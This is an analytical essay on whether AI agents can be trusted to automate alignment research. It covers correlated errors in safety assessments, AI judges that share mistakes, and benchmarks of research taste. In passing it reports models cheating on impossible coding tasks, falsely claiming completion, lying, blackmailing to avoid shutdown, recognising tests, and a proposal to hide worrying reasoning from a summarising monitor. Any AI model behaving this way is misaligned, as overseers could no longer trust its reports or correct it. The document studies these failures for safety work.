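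Rerunning an experiment helps rule out noise, but it doesn't rule out a bug that recurs every time or show whether a real effect matters. If the new models all write slightly shorter answers, for example, that difference will appear in every rerun even if it is unimportant. A current agent would surely flag a model that said it would invite leading Nazis to dinner, as one of the emergent misalignment models did, but both the agent and a tired researcher might miss a model that had become slightly less likely to admit mistakes.

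For now, it seems sensible for agents to rerun every surprising result and for people to decide which of those that replicate deserve a week of work. This only works if the agents report what they notice, which Huang and colleagues found they don't always do. A research lead could ask agents to list anomalies separately from their conclusions, including any unrelated to the score. She could also plant a known defect in a few runs and check whether the agents list it.

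## Judging what a body of results shows about safety

After a team has interpreted each of its experiments, someone has to judge what they show together about the next model. This overall safety assessment might be a safety case (a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use), a risk report or one researcher's judgement. Bowkis and colleagues note that a company could base it on a survey of its research staff. The assessment has to show that the risk is low, and it has to be calibrated. If assessors gave each of a hundred systems a 1% chance of scheming, about one should be scheming.

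### The undetected-errors argument

Bowkis and colleagues picture a series of AI agents, each more capable than the last. People and copies of the current agent work out how to align the next one and write an assessment of it. If the assessment is good enough, the company deploys the new agent, which then joins the work on its successor. Each assessment therefore has to estimate both whether the new agent is scheming and whether people will be able to check its research well enough to assess the agent after it.

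This plan could fail because the first agent is already scheming and sabotages the research, or because nobody finds a way to align the next agent and everyone knows it. Bowkis and colleagues set both cases aside. They are worried about a team that believes it has succeeded and is wrong, even though no agent meant any harm. Their argument has four steps:

1. Nobody can safely measure the alignment of a powerful system directly, because that would mean putting it where it could do serious damage and watching. Researchers measure proxies, such as honesty tests, and then judge how much these show about the system itself.
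2. An assessment will probably combine many such results. The results share assumptions and methods, so if one is misleading, others may be too, and somebody has to judge how far they depend on one another.
3. Human judgement is systematically flawed on both questions. Agents trained on human ratings learn the same flaws, and human reviewers then overlook the resulting errors.
4. The assessment can therefore be confident and wrong, even if every experiment in it is correct.

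The argument depends most on its third step, which is supported mainly by historical cases. Cases like the aether show that a whole field can be wrong together, but not how often alignment researchers would be. Carlsmith gives a reason to limit the claim in *Can we safely automate alignment research*. He compares much alignment research to normal science, which he says people have a good record of evaluating, while their record is much weaker in fields such as philosophy and futurism. If he is right, reviewers could judge fairly well whether the sycophancy training worked, but they would be less reliable at judging whether the result is evidence about a system whose work they can't check.

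### Why agents' errors may be harder to catch

Human researchers make these mistakes too, so the argument against automation holds only if agents' errors are worse or harder to find. Bowkis and colleagues give five reasons to expect agents' errors to be harder to find.

The most general reason is that training on human ratings rewards research that looks right to reviewers, so it removes the errors they notice and leaves the rest. Suppose an agent makes 90 obvious errors and 10 subtle ones, and reviewers catch 90% of the obvious errors and 10% of the subtle ones. They catch 82 errors and miss 18. If training then removes nine-tenths of the obvious errors, 19 errors are left, of which reviewers catch about 9 and miss about 10. The research has improved, but reviewers now catch about half of its errors instead of 82%, and nearly all the errors they miss are subtle.

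In this example, training for approval reduces the number of undetected errors. It would increase them if it also taught agents to make weak work look convincing, and there are some signs of that. On a test with impossible coding tasks, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 claimed to have finished in 29% of samples. In the comments on *Alignment will happen by default*, an essay by Adrià Garriga-Alonso, one user said they had asked ChatGPT for quotations from a scanned document and it had invented some that looked like exactly what they wanted. Another commenter thought this was ordinary hallucination, since any invented quotation would resemble the one requested. Under either explanation, a reviewer would find the invented quotations equally hard to spot.

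Agents may also make mistakes that a human researcher would be unlikely to make, so a reviewer might not think to look for them. Bowkis and colleagues imagine an agent that names a file "scheming_test.py", which reveals the test's purpose to the model being tested. Such mistakes seem the easiest of the five problems to reduce, because a lab can add each one to a checklist once someone has found it.

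The volume of research is harder to deal with, because agents can produce far more than people can read, and reviewers may feel pressure to approve it quickly. A company could ask an agent to pick out the few papers that matter most, but the assessment would depend on that agent's judgement. Bowkis and colleagues suggest that an agent could instead write a few new papers that capture what a large body of research found. A second agent would try to predict the original conclusions from the new papers, and the first would be scored on the accuracy of those predictions. People would have much less to read, but even if the second agent predicted every conclusion correctly, the new papers would reproduce any mistake the original conclusions share.

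The case for a system's safety may eventually rest on concepts that people can't follow, however much time they spend reviewing it. This doesn't apply to current agents, because experts can still read and reject their papers. The remaining reason, correlation between agents' errors, already applies.

### Ten results that share one assumption

Suppose a company starts with even odds that its next model is safe, and each of ten results doubles the odds. If the results are independent, the odds rise to 2¹⁰, or 1,024 to 1, which leaves about a 0.1% chance that the model is unsafe.

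Now suppose that all ten results assume the model behaves the same way in tests as in real use, and that this has a 10% chance of being false. If it is false, the results show nothing and the risk is still 50%. As long as the results themselves don't bear on whether the assumption is true, the overall risk is:

0.9 × 0.1% + 0.1 × 50% ≈ 5%

That is about fifty times the first figure, although nobody made a mistake in any of the experiments.

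| Evidence | Risk that the model is unsafe |
|---|---|
| None | 50% |
| Ten independent results | 0.1% |
| Ten results that share the assumption | 5.1% |
| Twenty results that share the assumption | 5.0% |
| Ten results that share it, and one that does not need it | 2.6% |
| Ten results that share it, after a check cuts the chance that it is false to 1% | 0.6% |

Doubling the number of similar results barely reduces the risk, while adding one result that doesn't need their shared assumption halves it. A team that can list what its results have in common knows what to work on next. Agents can easily produce ten more similar results, but these would make the assessment longer and more impressive without making the model safer.

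The risk could also be higher than 5%, because good results can be evidence that a model recognises tests. Suppose safe models pass every test, as do unsafe models that can recognise tests, while other unsafe models pass each test half the time. Of 1,000 models, 500 are safe, 50 are unsafe and can recognise tests, and 450 are unsafe and can't. Fewer than one of those 450 would pass all ten tests, so about 50 of the 550 models with perfect records would be unsafe, or 9%.

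Anthropic has faced this assumption in practice. In *Alignment is not solved*, Leike writes that his team saw early signs that its models could tell when they were being tested, and examined the models' internals to estimate how much this mattered. For Claude Opus 4.5, the team found and removed a dataset that caused a lot of this awareness. The final model was less aware of tests and less misaligned, so Leike's best guess is that test awareness explains only a small part of the measured improvement. Work like this reduces the 10% in the example, which more audits of the same kind can't do.

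Many shared assumptions are harder to identify. Bowkis and colleagues point out that results can depend on one another as a group even when no two are correlated. For example, any two of three methods might fail independently, yet all three might never work at once. The dependencies can also change suddenly. If a new model learns to manipulate its own training, every paper that assumed models couldn't do this becomes unreliable. Engineers who write safety cases sometimes draw the dependencies as a network of probabilities, but this helps only with the dependencies they have thought of.

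### How much AI judges' errors overlap

A company might ask several different models to review the same research, hoping to get independent evidence. One commenter under *Alignment is not solved* argues that human science is trustworthy because separate groups make different mistakes and criticise one another, and that research by one model or a few related ones lacks this protection.

Statisticians can estimate how many independent judges a panel is worth. If *n* judges have errors with an average correlation of *r*, the effective number is:

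*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)

This equals *n* with no correlation and 1 with perfect correlation. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) gave nine models from seven families 1,000 pairs of sentences and asked whether the first sentence implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. The correct answer was the one most of 100 human annotators had chosen. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.39, so the nine were worth about 2.2 independent judges, and adding more such models could not raise this above 2.6.

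When all nine models agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, while nine independent judges of the same accuracy would have been right 99.99% of the time. Better ways of combining the votes recovered at most 11% of the accuracy lost to correlation. Kohli also reports that the effective number for human annotators was between 4.0 and 5.8 on three datasets, compared with 2.2 to 2.5 for the models. This supports the claim that models share more errors than people do, although the test probably favours people because it defines the right answer as the majority human view.

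Newer models do not seem more independent. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 choose the better of two answers. Each was right 91–93% of the time, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so together they were equivalent to about 1.4 independent judges. They made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) had already found that models' mistakes become more alike as the models become more capable.

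Using models from different companies may help less than expected. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found higher correlations between models from the same developer. But in the comparison by Hossain and colleagues, pairs of leading models from different companies were about as correlated as pairs from Google alone. Adding five weaker open models to six leading ones doubled the effective number of judges, from 1.9 to 3.8. Yet a majority vote of the three best models was still more accurate than one of the mixed panel, 93.3% against 91.5%, so a lab shouldn't pursue independence without regard for accuracy.

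Forecasting is closer to safety assessment, because the answer is a probability. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) asked three older models 568 forecasting questions and found that their errors had an average correlation of 0.77. Spiro cites 0.1 to 0.3 as typical for people. The gap is probably exaggerated, because Spiro defines an error as the forecast minus the outcome. On that measure, two forecasters who answered 50% to every question would have perfectly correlated errors.

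None of these studies used long safety assessments, so nobody knows how strongly agents' errors would correlate on them. Even so, a company should not treat five models' approval of an assessment as five independent opinions.

### When agents invent the measure

Bowkis and colleagues expect agents to start inventing the measures they optimise against. If that happens, any flaw that reviewers miss in a measure will affect all the research that relies on it.

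In the sycophancy project, suppose an agent proposes to measure candour by how often a model admits it is unsure, and reviewers agree. Other agents then develop ten methods that raise the score. The assessment lists ten successes, but the models may have learned to express doubt about trivial things while staying confident about their serious mistakes. If so, all ten results would be wrong because they rely on the same flawed measure.

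If the agents that raise a score are copies of the agent that invented the measure, they are less likely to recognise a flaw in it, even while they exploit that flaw. A lab could ask someone else to write the held-out test. Because leading models make many of the same errors, a person is probably a better choice than another company's model, at least while people can still understand what the measure is for.

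### Whether alignment can correct its mistakes

Most sciences recover from bad judgement because later experiments expose it. Bowkis and colleagues think this works well in physics, where hypotheses are easy to test, and less well in psychology, where they are harder to test. They think alignment is worse off than either, because a company may deploy a system before anyone finds the mistake in its assessment.

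In *Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities*, Charlie Griffin, of the same institute, describes the problem as a trade-off between direct and safe feedback. A new drug can be tested on patients, which shows directly whether it works but may kill them, or in a petri dish, which is safe but may not predict what happens in patients. Researchers who want to make AI more profitable have options in between. They can train a system to make money in a simulated trading account, then in a real one, and then by raising the value of a company. The risk grows at each step, but a company that fails can usually try again.

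Griffin sees no equivalent final step for superintelligence, because running the experiment would itself cause the catastrophe. He is less sure about the earlier steps. He says that alignment might lack safe feedback, and that much depends on whether somebody can find alignment tasks with feedback that is both fairly safe and fairly direct.

Leike's evidence that researchers can learn from one model to the next comes mostly from 2025. Early that year, models trained with a lot of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) worried him enough to write an internal memo. Claude 3.7 Sonnet often cheated on coding tests, OpenAI's o3 lied a lot, and most of these models would blackmail people to avoid being shut down. But in Anthropic's automated audits, Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September, did much better than the models released in May, and Opus 4.5 did better still in November.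 Some fairly simple training data reduced blackmail and similar behaviour to essentially zero. Leike's plan requires people to align only a model about as good as they are at alignment research, and he expects them to be able to read its work.

Garriga-Alonso goes further, writing in a passage Transformer quotes that "we can fail at it many times and still be OK". He expects no single model to gain a decisive advantage, because new models need a lot of capital and progress has been smooth. In *Alignment will happen by default*, he adds that an aligned model can help to supervise a slightly better successor. One of his examples is an experiment in which researchers trained a model against a lie detector that reads its internal activity. The model's rate of lying fell from 25% to 5%, even though the researchers never updated the detector during training.

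People can learn from a failure only if they notice it, the harm is limited, and the lesson still applies to the next model. These conditions largely held in 2025. When xAI's Grok 4 called itself MechaHitler, the problem was obvious without a sophisticated evaluation, and the harm was not catastrophic. So the claim that alignment lacks safe feedback is too strong for the systems companies have deployed so far.

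But even some obvious failures have lasted through several generations of models. A commenter replied to Garriga-Alonso that Claude Opus 4.5 still cheated on impossible coding tasks 35% of the time when the prompt asked it to report the problem instead. Bowkis and colleagues put the rate at 45% for the later Opus 4.7 without special instructions. These figures don't show a worsening trend because the prompts differed, but the cheating has clearly not gone away.

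Failures that nobody notices are a bigger problem for the optimists. Evan Hubinger, writing as evhub, says that misaligned models have been easy to fix so far because people could read what they did and see that it was wrong. Leike agrees that this will end, and writes that once people can't follow what models do, the work will feel more like raising a score "that you can't look at and don't fully trust". Garriga-Alonso's point about smooth progress is mainly a reason to expect limited harm. It doesn't show that people will notice a subtle error, and small steps between models don't help if each new assessment repeats the last one's mistake.

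By a rough calculation, the risk of serious failure depends heavily on how often developers notice misalignment. Suppose each of ten generations has an independent 5% chance of being misaligned despite a good assessment. If developers notice and repair 90% of such cases before serious harm, the chance of at least one serious failure is about 5%. If they notice half, it is 22%, and if they notice none, it is 40%. The record of 2025 suggests that developers catch a high share of cases in models that people understand. It is little evidence of how many they would catch in models people don't understand, which neither side has measured.

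Researchers can begin to measure how well reviewers catch mistakes by planting errors. Bowkis and colleagues propose that one team should have an agent hide mistakes in a collection of research papers while another team, helped by agents, tries to find them. evhub wants to test whole training methods in a similar way, on models that researchers have deliberately made misaligned. Planted errors, like implanted behaviours, may be easier to find than natural ones, so a high detection rate would be only mildly reassuring. But if reviewers missed most of the planted errors, that would be a strong reason not to rely on correcting mistakes after deployment.

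## Measuring whether models share expert researchers' judgement

Researchers usually measure a model's research taste by its agreement rate with experts, which is how often the model and an expert prefer the same item of a pair. They rely on experts because the question of which safety project deserves the next four months has no known right answer to check against, whereas a team testing error detection can plant an error in a paper and count how often reviewers find it. The agreement rate is a good measure only if experts agree with one another, and on alignment proposals they agree less than one might hope.

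*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) describes a benchmark in which a model predicts which of two AI safety research proposals an experienced researcher preferred.

### How the researchers built TASTE

Someone who wanted to repeat the study would follow six steps.

1. **Collect human proposals.** Baig and colleagues started with 93 that researchers at Anthropic, Redwood Research (an AI safety organisation) and the UK's AI Security Institute had pitched to Anthropic's Fellows Program, a four-month research fellowship.
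2. **Turn them into questions.** Claude Opus 4.6 read each proposal and wrote questions that might have motivated it. One asked what research would help when defences against prompt injection score well on benchmarks but fail against new attacks in real use. The team dropped questions that were vague or gave away the original idea, added some of its own, and ended up with 45.
3. **Generate new proposals.** For each question, Opus 4.6 wrote 80 short proposals and kept the 20 it rated highest. An agent then picked three, with some human guidance, favouring variety and resemblance to the human proposals. After a round of rewriting, this left 135 proposals.
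4. **Have researchers score them alone.** Ten safety researchers with six months to four years of experience took part, four to each question. They gave each proposal an overall score from 1 to 5 and rated their confidence on each question as weak, medium or strong. A 1 meant a typical language-model idea, a 3 the sort of thing a research trainee might pitch over lunch, and a 5 the level of an experienced full-time researcher.
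5. **Have them discuss and revise.** The four researchers split into two pairs. Each pair talked through its disagreements, and then each person revised their own scores.
6. **Filter the results.** The team compared proposals scored by the same researcher. It kept a pair only if that researcher had strong confidence on both proposals after discussion and had scored them at least two points apart. This left 166 pairs, but one proposal appeared in 40 of them, so the team capped each proposal at ten appearances. The final benchmark has 92 pairs drawn from 50 proposals.

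For every five questions, the researchers had 90 minutes to score alone and 60 minutes to discuss. That comes to about 90 researcher-hours, or roughly one for each pair in the benchmark.

Two of these steps affect what the benchmark can measure. Opus 4.6 had already selected the proposals it judged best, so the test leaves out most of those that a model would easily reject, which probably makes the test harder for models. The scores in a pair must also differ by at least two points, so TASTE never pairs two proposals that the researcher scored 4 or 5. It therefore doesn't test the harder choice that a research lead faces between two good projects.

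### How often the researchers agreed

To check the scores, Baig and colleagues compared each researcher's preferences with those of the two people in the other discussion pair, who had scored the same proposals without discussing them with that researcher. Random choices would give 50% agreement.

| Researcher's confidence | Agreement before discussion | Agreement after discussion |
|---|---|---|
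| Weak | 56% | 46% |
| Medium | 49% | 42% |
| Strong | 59% | 68% |
| All | 53% | 49% |

Before discussion, experienced researchers agreed about which of two proposals was better only 53% of the time. Discussion did not raise agreement overall. Agreement was clearly above chance only for confident judgements made after discussion, where it was 68%.

It is less certain that the discussion caused the improvement. Among confident judgements, agreement rose from 59% to 68%, but with only 70 comparisons before and 58 after, chance could easily produce a rise of nine points. Averaging two partners' solo scores gave 57%, which suggests that discussion has an effect beyond averaging, though that figure is based on only 44 comparisons. Discussion may teach people which of their opinions they can defend, so that "strong confidence" means more afterwards.

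Requiring a two-point gap raised agreement further, from 68% to 83%, but left only 18 comparisons. To get more, Baig and colleagues also paired proposals written for different questions. Often no other researcher had scored both proposals in such a pair, so the team took one score for each from people who had not discussed it with the original researcher, and compared the two scores. On the final benchmark, this method gives 77% agreement over 85 pairs, with the other seven tied. The figure ranged from 70% to 82% when the team chose at random which pairs the cap removed. Agreement was 83% on the 50 pairs where another researcher had scored both proposals.

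A simple model helps to interpret these numbers. Suppose every pair has a right answer, and two researchers each find it with probability *a*, making their mistakes independently. They agree when both are right or both are wrong:

agreement = *a*² + (1 − *a*)²

Agreement of 77% implies that each researcher is right about 87% of the time, while agreement of 53% implies about 62%. On these assumptions, a perfect judge would match the benchmark's answers only 87% of the time, and a model with better taste than the researchers could score above 77%.

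But the researchers probably share some mistakes, because all ten came from two organisations, the MATS fellowship and the Constellation research centre. If so, they are right less often than this calculation suggests. The benchmark also mostly reflects the judgement of a few people, since three of the ten researchers supplied 79 of the 92 preferences, and one of them supplied 38.

### Why they disagreed

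The team recorded the discussions, and Claude Fable 5 summarised 129 disagreements and sorted them by main cause.

| Main cause | Share of disagreements |
|---|---|
| Different empirical expectations, such as how well a technique will generalise | 23% |
| Different weights on importance, tractability and novelty | 21% |
| One researcher misread the proposal | 17% |
| One researcher did not know of relevant earlier work | 9% |
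| Both found the text confusing | 6% |
| Unclear how far the proposal had to answer the question | 5% |
| Other | 19% |

The shares are rough because a model did the sorting, but they suggest that much of the disagreement has little to do with taste. About a third of it comes from misreadings, confusing text and unfamiliar literature, and researchers with more time and a search engine could probably have avoided most of that.

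Disagreements about empirical predictions are closer to what people mean by taste. If one researcher expects a lie detector to keep working on new topics and another doesn't, they will give different ratings to a proposal that relies on it. An experiment could show who was right, though it might take months, and some of these disagreements were about how future AI systems will behave.

Experiments can't settle how much weight to put on novelty. In one discussion, a researcher preferred a proposal to check whether jailbreaks leave detectable traces in a model, because it was a simple first step that others could build on. Her partner thought it only followed the instructions in the question and preferred a less obvious idea. They understood each other but kept their rankings. A model's ranking can't match both of theirs, so any model will score below 100% partly because people value different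 things.

### How the models did

Baig and colleagues tested 19 models, the newest released in July 2026. They showed the models each pair of proposals in both orders, with and without the questions that had prompted the proposals, and averaged the answers.

A model that guesses on 92 pairs would score 50% on average, with a standard error of √(0.5 × 0.5 / 92), or about 5.2 percentage points, so 95% of such models would score between about 40% and 60%. Every model in the test scored between 41% and 60%.

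The table gives results for seven of the models and the estimate for researchers. The last three columns split the pairs by whether both proposals answered the same question and whether the model could see that question.

| | All 92 pairs | Different questions, shown (74 pairs) | Same question, shown (18 pairs) | Same question, hidden (18 pairs) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers | 77% | 76% | 82% | – |
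| Claude Fable 5 | 60% | 69% | 31% | 47% |
| Kimi K3 | 59% | 66% | 33% | 53% |
| Grok 4.5 | 58% | 57% | 28% | 50% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 56% | 60% | 67% | 50% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 51% | 52% | 22% | 39% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 48% | 49% | 28% | 50% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 41% | 47% | 22% | 56% |

Fable 5 scored highest, at 60%, which is near the limit of what guessing could plausibly produce. If all 19 models had guessed independently, the chance that at least one would score this high is between a third and a half. The uncertainty is larger than this calculation suggests, because the 92 pairs reuse the same 50 proposals. The score is therefore weak evidence that even the best model shares the researchers' taste.

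The evidence that models fall short of the researchers is stronger, since the researchers' 77% agreement is well above Fable 5's range of roughly 50% to 70%. But this evidence also depends on a handful of proposals, four of which appear ten times each. Without those four, 52 pairs remain, on which agreement among researchers falls to about 70% and Fable 5 scores 62%. With so few pairs, that gap could be noise. Haiku 4.5, a small model from 2025 that outscored the much stronger Opus 5 on the full set, drops to about 40%.

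Fable 5 improved when it reasoned for longer, from 48% at its lowest effort setting to 60% at its highest. It also rose from 46% to 58% when it scored proposals one at a time. No other model improved in both formats. Improving in both formats makes luck a less likely explanation for Fable 5's score, although both used the same pairs.

The order of the proposals affected the models' answers. Swapping them had the largest effect on Alibaba's Qwen3.7-Max, changing the probability it gave to its preferred proposal by 25 percentage points on average. Much of that was inconsistency, because its answer changed by 16 points when the researchers asked again in the same order. Fable 5's answers changed by only about four points in both cases. Models that were less sensitive to order tended to score higher.

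The models also gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered the question, which the instructions given to both people and models said to ignore. When both proposals answered the same question, 42% of the models' explanations relied mainly on which answered it better, compared with 5% when the questions differed. Hiding the question raised five leading models' scores on the same-question pairs by an average of 17 points. Guessing could score anywhere from about 27% to 73% on these 18 pairs, so any single model's result is weak evidence, but most of the models did worse with the question visible. The habit of sticking closely to a request, which is useful in an assistant, may make a model a poor judge of research.

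Baig and colleagues also asked five models which proposal in each pair was more important, more tractable and more novel. The models' judgements of importance correlated strongly with their own preferences (0.56 to 0.83) but only weakly with the researchers' preferences (0.07 to 0.23). The researchers tended to prefer the proposals that the models considered more novel (0.36 to 0.51), while the models' own preferences had little to do with novelty. Either the models are poor judges of importance, or these researchers valued novelty more than they should have. The benchmark counts the disagreement as the model's error in both cases.

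Small changes in the instructions also affected the scores. In the main test, models had to predict a particular researcher's preference. When the team asked for the models' own judgement instead, Opus 5 rose from 51% to 62%, Fable 5 stayed at 60% and Claude Sonnet 5 fell from 52% to 46%. Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, reached 66% when it also saw examples of the researchers' past ratings. The team left such examples out of the main test because models derived crude rules from them. One model described a researcher as someone who "clusters at 3" and marks down projects that rely heavily on synthetic data. With so few pairs and so many possible settings, the ranking of models means little.

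### Whether the comparison is fair

One reader objected that the researchers could discuss and revise their judgements while the models could not, and that the researchers had done no better than chance before they talked. The author who replied agreed with both points. He thought giving a model more time to reason was a more principled test than making several copies imitate a discussion, because a capable reasoning model should use the time more efficiently. But he accepted that it might be fairer to conclude that models do worse than pairs of researchers who have talked. The reader also wondered whether the models mainly lacked debate with each other, which the study didn't test.

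The detailed results strengthen this objection. Most pairs in the benchmark have proposals for different questions, strong confidence and a two-point gap. Researchers agreed on such pairs 59% of the time before discussion and 79% afterwards. So before discussion, they agreed with one another about as often as Fable 5 agrees with the benchmark. The two rates aren't strictly comparable, because they come from different pairs and the preferences before discussion were noisier. Still, the study gives little reason to think that a researcher working alone for a few minutes would judge these proposals much better than the best model.

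Another reader thought the researchers and the models both had too little time. The researchers spent about ten minutes on each proposal, including discussion, and the models wrote fairly short answers without searching the web. Unfamiliarity with earlier work caused 9% of the human disagreements, and a model with a search tool could look that work up. A real decision to commit two people to a project for four months would get more attention.

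The most serious problem is that researchers can agree and still be wrong. Baig and colleagues acknowledge that human judgement has to serve as the standard on the tasks that are hardest to check, which is why they looked for cases where people agree. This makes sense if the aim is to replace some of the feedback researchers give each other, since a model that predicted that feedback well would save them time. It is less useful for testing whether a model can choose better problems than people. If a model noticed something important that all ten researchers had missed, its answer would count as wrong on TASTE.

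The small size of the benchmark is easier to fix. To have a reasonable chance of telling a model with 70% accuracy apart from researchers with 77%, the benchmark would need about 600 independent pairs. At TASTE's rate of one researcher-hour per pair, and the $150 an hour that Chen and colleagues paid their human researchers, that would cost about $90,000. A large AI company could easily afford this, but it would also have to find enough experienced researchers willing to do the rating. The TASTE team recommends giving researchers only proposals in their own specialities, which should reduce the noise.

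### A blind trial with real stakes

TASTE tests whether models can judge proposals. In an appendix, Baig and colleagues describe a small trial of whether a model could write a proposal that people would choose. In December 2025, they used an earlier system to generate 40 proposals on AI control, the study of how to keep a model from doing damage even if it is misaligned. One team member read all 40 and picked three, and the other two members chose the best two of those. After minor edits to style and format, the team entered both in the first selection round for the January 2026 Fellows Program without telling the selectors.

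Nobody noticed that a model had written either proposal. One was to test whether an AI agent could write its reasoning so that a second model, which summarises it for human overseers, would leave out the worrying parts. It ranked 37th of 74. The other, which came last, was to compare many ways of structuring a model's written reasoning, such as making it break a problem into smaller questions, to see which made the reasoning a more faithful account of how the model reached its answer.

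A middling rank against proposals by professional safety researchers is respectable for a model of that time. But people had picked the best two of 40, so the trial tested human taste as well as the model's writing. One of the team's two favourites came last, so either the team or the selectors had misjudged it. The reviewers spent at most 30 minutes on each proposal, and the team thinks the result partly reflects how little reviewers can judge in that time.

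The team also had researchers compare human proposals directly with model-written ones. Each kind won about half the time, but the raters also agreed with one another only about half the time. Random choices would have produced the same results, so the comparison doesn't show which proposals were better or whether they were equally good.

### Rating arguments instead of conclusions

Another way to get experts to agree is to ask them an easier question. In *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments*, Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues (2025) study "conceptual questions", which have no accessible right answer and no accepted method for finding one. They think people can judge a particular argument about such a question more reliably than they can judge the answer. For example, it is much easier to say whether an objection to utilitarianism has already been answered than whether utilitarianism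 is true.

Each item in the dataset pairs a short text that takes a position with a critique of it. Experts rate how central the attacked issue is, how well the attack succeeds, and whether the critique is correct and clear. They also note irrelevant material and give an overall score from 0 to 1.

One text contains an argument meant to derive a moral conclusion from purely factual premises: Aunt Dahlia believes that Bertie ought to marry Madeline, and all of Aunt Dahlia's beliefs are true, so Bertie ought to marry Madeline. One critique is that the first premise already contains an "ought". This is wrong, though it sounds right, because the premise is only about what Aunt Dahlia believes. Three experts gave this critique overall scores of 0, 0 and 0.05, while Claude Opus 4 gave it 0.9. Another critique is that the moral claim is hidden in the second premise, since calling all of Aunt Dahlia's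 beliefs true endorses her moral beliefs too. The experts gave that one 0.95, 1 and 1. The experts agree because they can check the reasoning step by step, which nobody can do with a forecast that a project will matter.

The main score compares how a model and a person rank critiques of the same text. If the person scores two critiques 0.9 and 0.3 and the model ranks them the other way round, the model gets a penalty of 0.6, the difference between the person's scores. The model's score is its average penalty over all comparisons. In September 2025, the best model, GPT-5, had an average penalty of 0.080, compared with 0.173 for random guessing. Extra reasoning made little difference. The researchers suspect this is because companies train models' reasoning mainly on mathematics and code, and the skill doesn't carry over to this task.

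A model could also score well by learning to reward a style of writing, because the long critiques that the researchers wrote themselves are almost always strong and model-written ones are disproportionately weak. TASTE avoids this problem because all its proposals came from the same process. The critique dataset also depends heavily on one person, Emery Cooper, who rated nearly every critique.

A larger version of the dataset makes up 60% of the Conceptual Reasoning Index, which Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues (2026) published with Anthropic in *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index*. Another 20% comes from a test of whether a model's opinions are logically consistent. For example, a model should not think that two claims are more likely to both be true than either one is alone. Consistency is worth checking, but a consistent model can still be wrong about everything that matters.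 The last 20% comes from multiple-choice questions in decision theory, about situations such as dealing with a near copy of oneself. Fable 5 already answers 98% of these correctly.

The index runs from 0 (random guessing) to 100, but human ratings are noisy, so the researchers estimate that even an ideal model would score about 91. Opus 5 led with 73.6 in August 2026. Scores had risen roughly in a straight line since late 2024, and the researchers loosely expected the argument ratings to start approaching their ceiling within about a year.

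The same Opus 5 scored 51% on TASTE's main test. Part of this difference may come from TASTE's noise and its sensitivity to instructions, but the tasks also differ. A model that can find the flaw in an argument may still be unable to tell which of two sound proposals will teach people something, because that depends on guesses about experiments nobody has run. Companies should therefore be careful about treating a high score on conceptual reasoning as a sign of research taste.

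### Using citations instead of experts

*TastyBench* (Mahajan and colleagues, 2025) uses citations instead of expert ratings. The researchers took 38 papers from early 2024 on improving language models' reasoning with reinforcement learning, and ranked them by how quickly they gathered citations over their first 15 months. They then gave models short descriptions of the papers' methods, without the results, and had them choose the more promising project in each pair. They turned these choices into a ranking and compared it with the citation ranking.

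Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1 all did badly, even when the researchers told them that only citations mattered. Longer summaries of the methods did not help much. The researchers concluded that these models did not have superhuman taste, but did not say that they were worse than people, because no people had tried the same task.

Citations are plentiful and, unlike expert ratings of a proposal, record what happened after publication. But as the researchers admit, citations may mostly reflect famous authors or access to a lot of computing power, and the test includes only published papers, so it can't show whether a model recognises ideas that will fail.

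In alignment research, neglect is one of the main reasons to choose a problem, but papers on neglected problems gather citations slowly, partly because few people work on those problems. A model that learns to predict citations well might therefore come to prefer crowded topics.

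## Training models to have research taste

Researchers can use comparisons of research ideas to train models as well as to test them. The usual recipe has three steps and closely follows the way companies train chatbots on human preferences:

1. Collect pairs of ideas and record which idea in each pair was better by some standard.
2. Train a reward model to predict the winner.
3. Have a second model, the idea generator, propose ideas. Score them with the reward model, and adjust the generator so that it writes more ideas like the high-scoring ones.

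Most of the human work is in the first step, building the reward model, because the model can then score any number of new ideas. What the generator learns depends on the standard used to score them. Researchers have tried citations, individual researchers' preferences and experimental results, but each of these rewards something besides quality.

### From comparisons to scores

A reward model typically gives each idea a score, *r*. The standard formula turns the scores of two ideas into the chance that the first one wins:

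P(first wins) = 1 / (1 + exp(*r*₂ − *r*₁))

Suppose the reward model gives a score of 2 to a proposal for testing lie detectors on new topics and 1 to a proposal for another jailbreak benchmark. The formula then gives a 73% chance that the researcher prefers the lie detector proposal. The chance would be 50% if the scores were equal and 95% if the lie detector proposal scored three points higher.

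Training adjusts the scores to make the recorded choices more likely. The penalty for each pair is −ln(*p*), where *p* is the probability the model gave to the researcher's choice. The penalty is 0.31 if she chose the lie detectors and 1.31 if she chose the benchmark, and the larger penalty moves the scores further.

Only the difference between two ideas' scores matters, so adding 10 to both would change nothing. The scores therefore rank ideas without showing whether any of them is worth pursuing. Training the generator has a similar limit. In the most common method, the generator writes several ideas for the same request, and training favours those that score above the group's average. If all eight ideas in a group are poor, the generator still learns to write more like the best one.

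### Learning from citations

Tong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste*, treat citations as the research community's judgment of a paper. They drew 720,341 pairs from a set of 2.1 million papers. The two papers in each pair came from the same field and period, but one had significantly more citations. Their judge model reads both titles and abstracts, writes some reasoning and picks one. During training, they rewarded it whenever it picked the more cited paper.

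The table gives results for a judge with 30 billion parameters. An answer counted as correct only if the judge picked the right paper whichever paper was shown first.

| Test | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Citations, papers up to 2024 | 69.7% | 82.7% |
| Citations, papers from 2025 | 71.7% | 83.1% |
| Peer-review scores at a machine-learning conference | 76.8% | 88.5% |
| Online attention | 78.1% | 86.3% |
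| Citations in physics, after training only on computer science | 64.4% | 70.9% |

Training also improved accuracy by 8 to 12 points on pairs matched by topic and on pairs linked to the same academic, so the judge learned more than how to recognise famous authors and busy fields.

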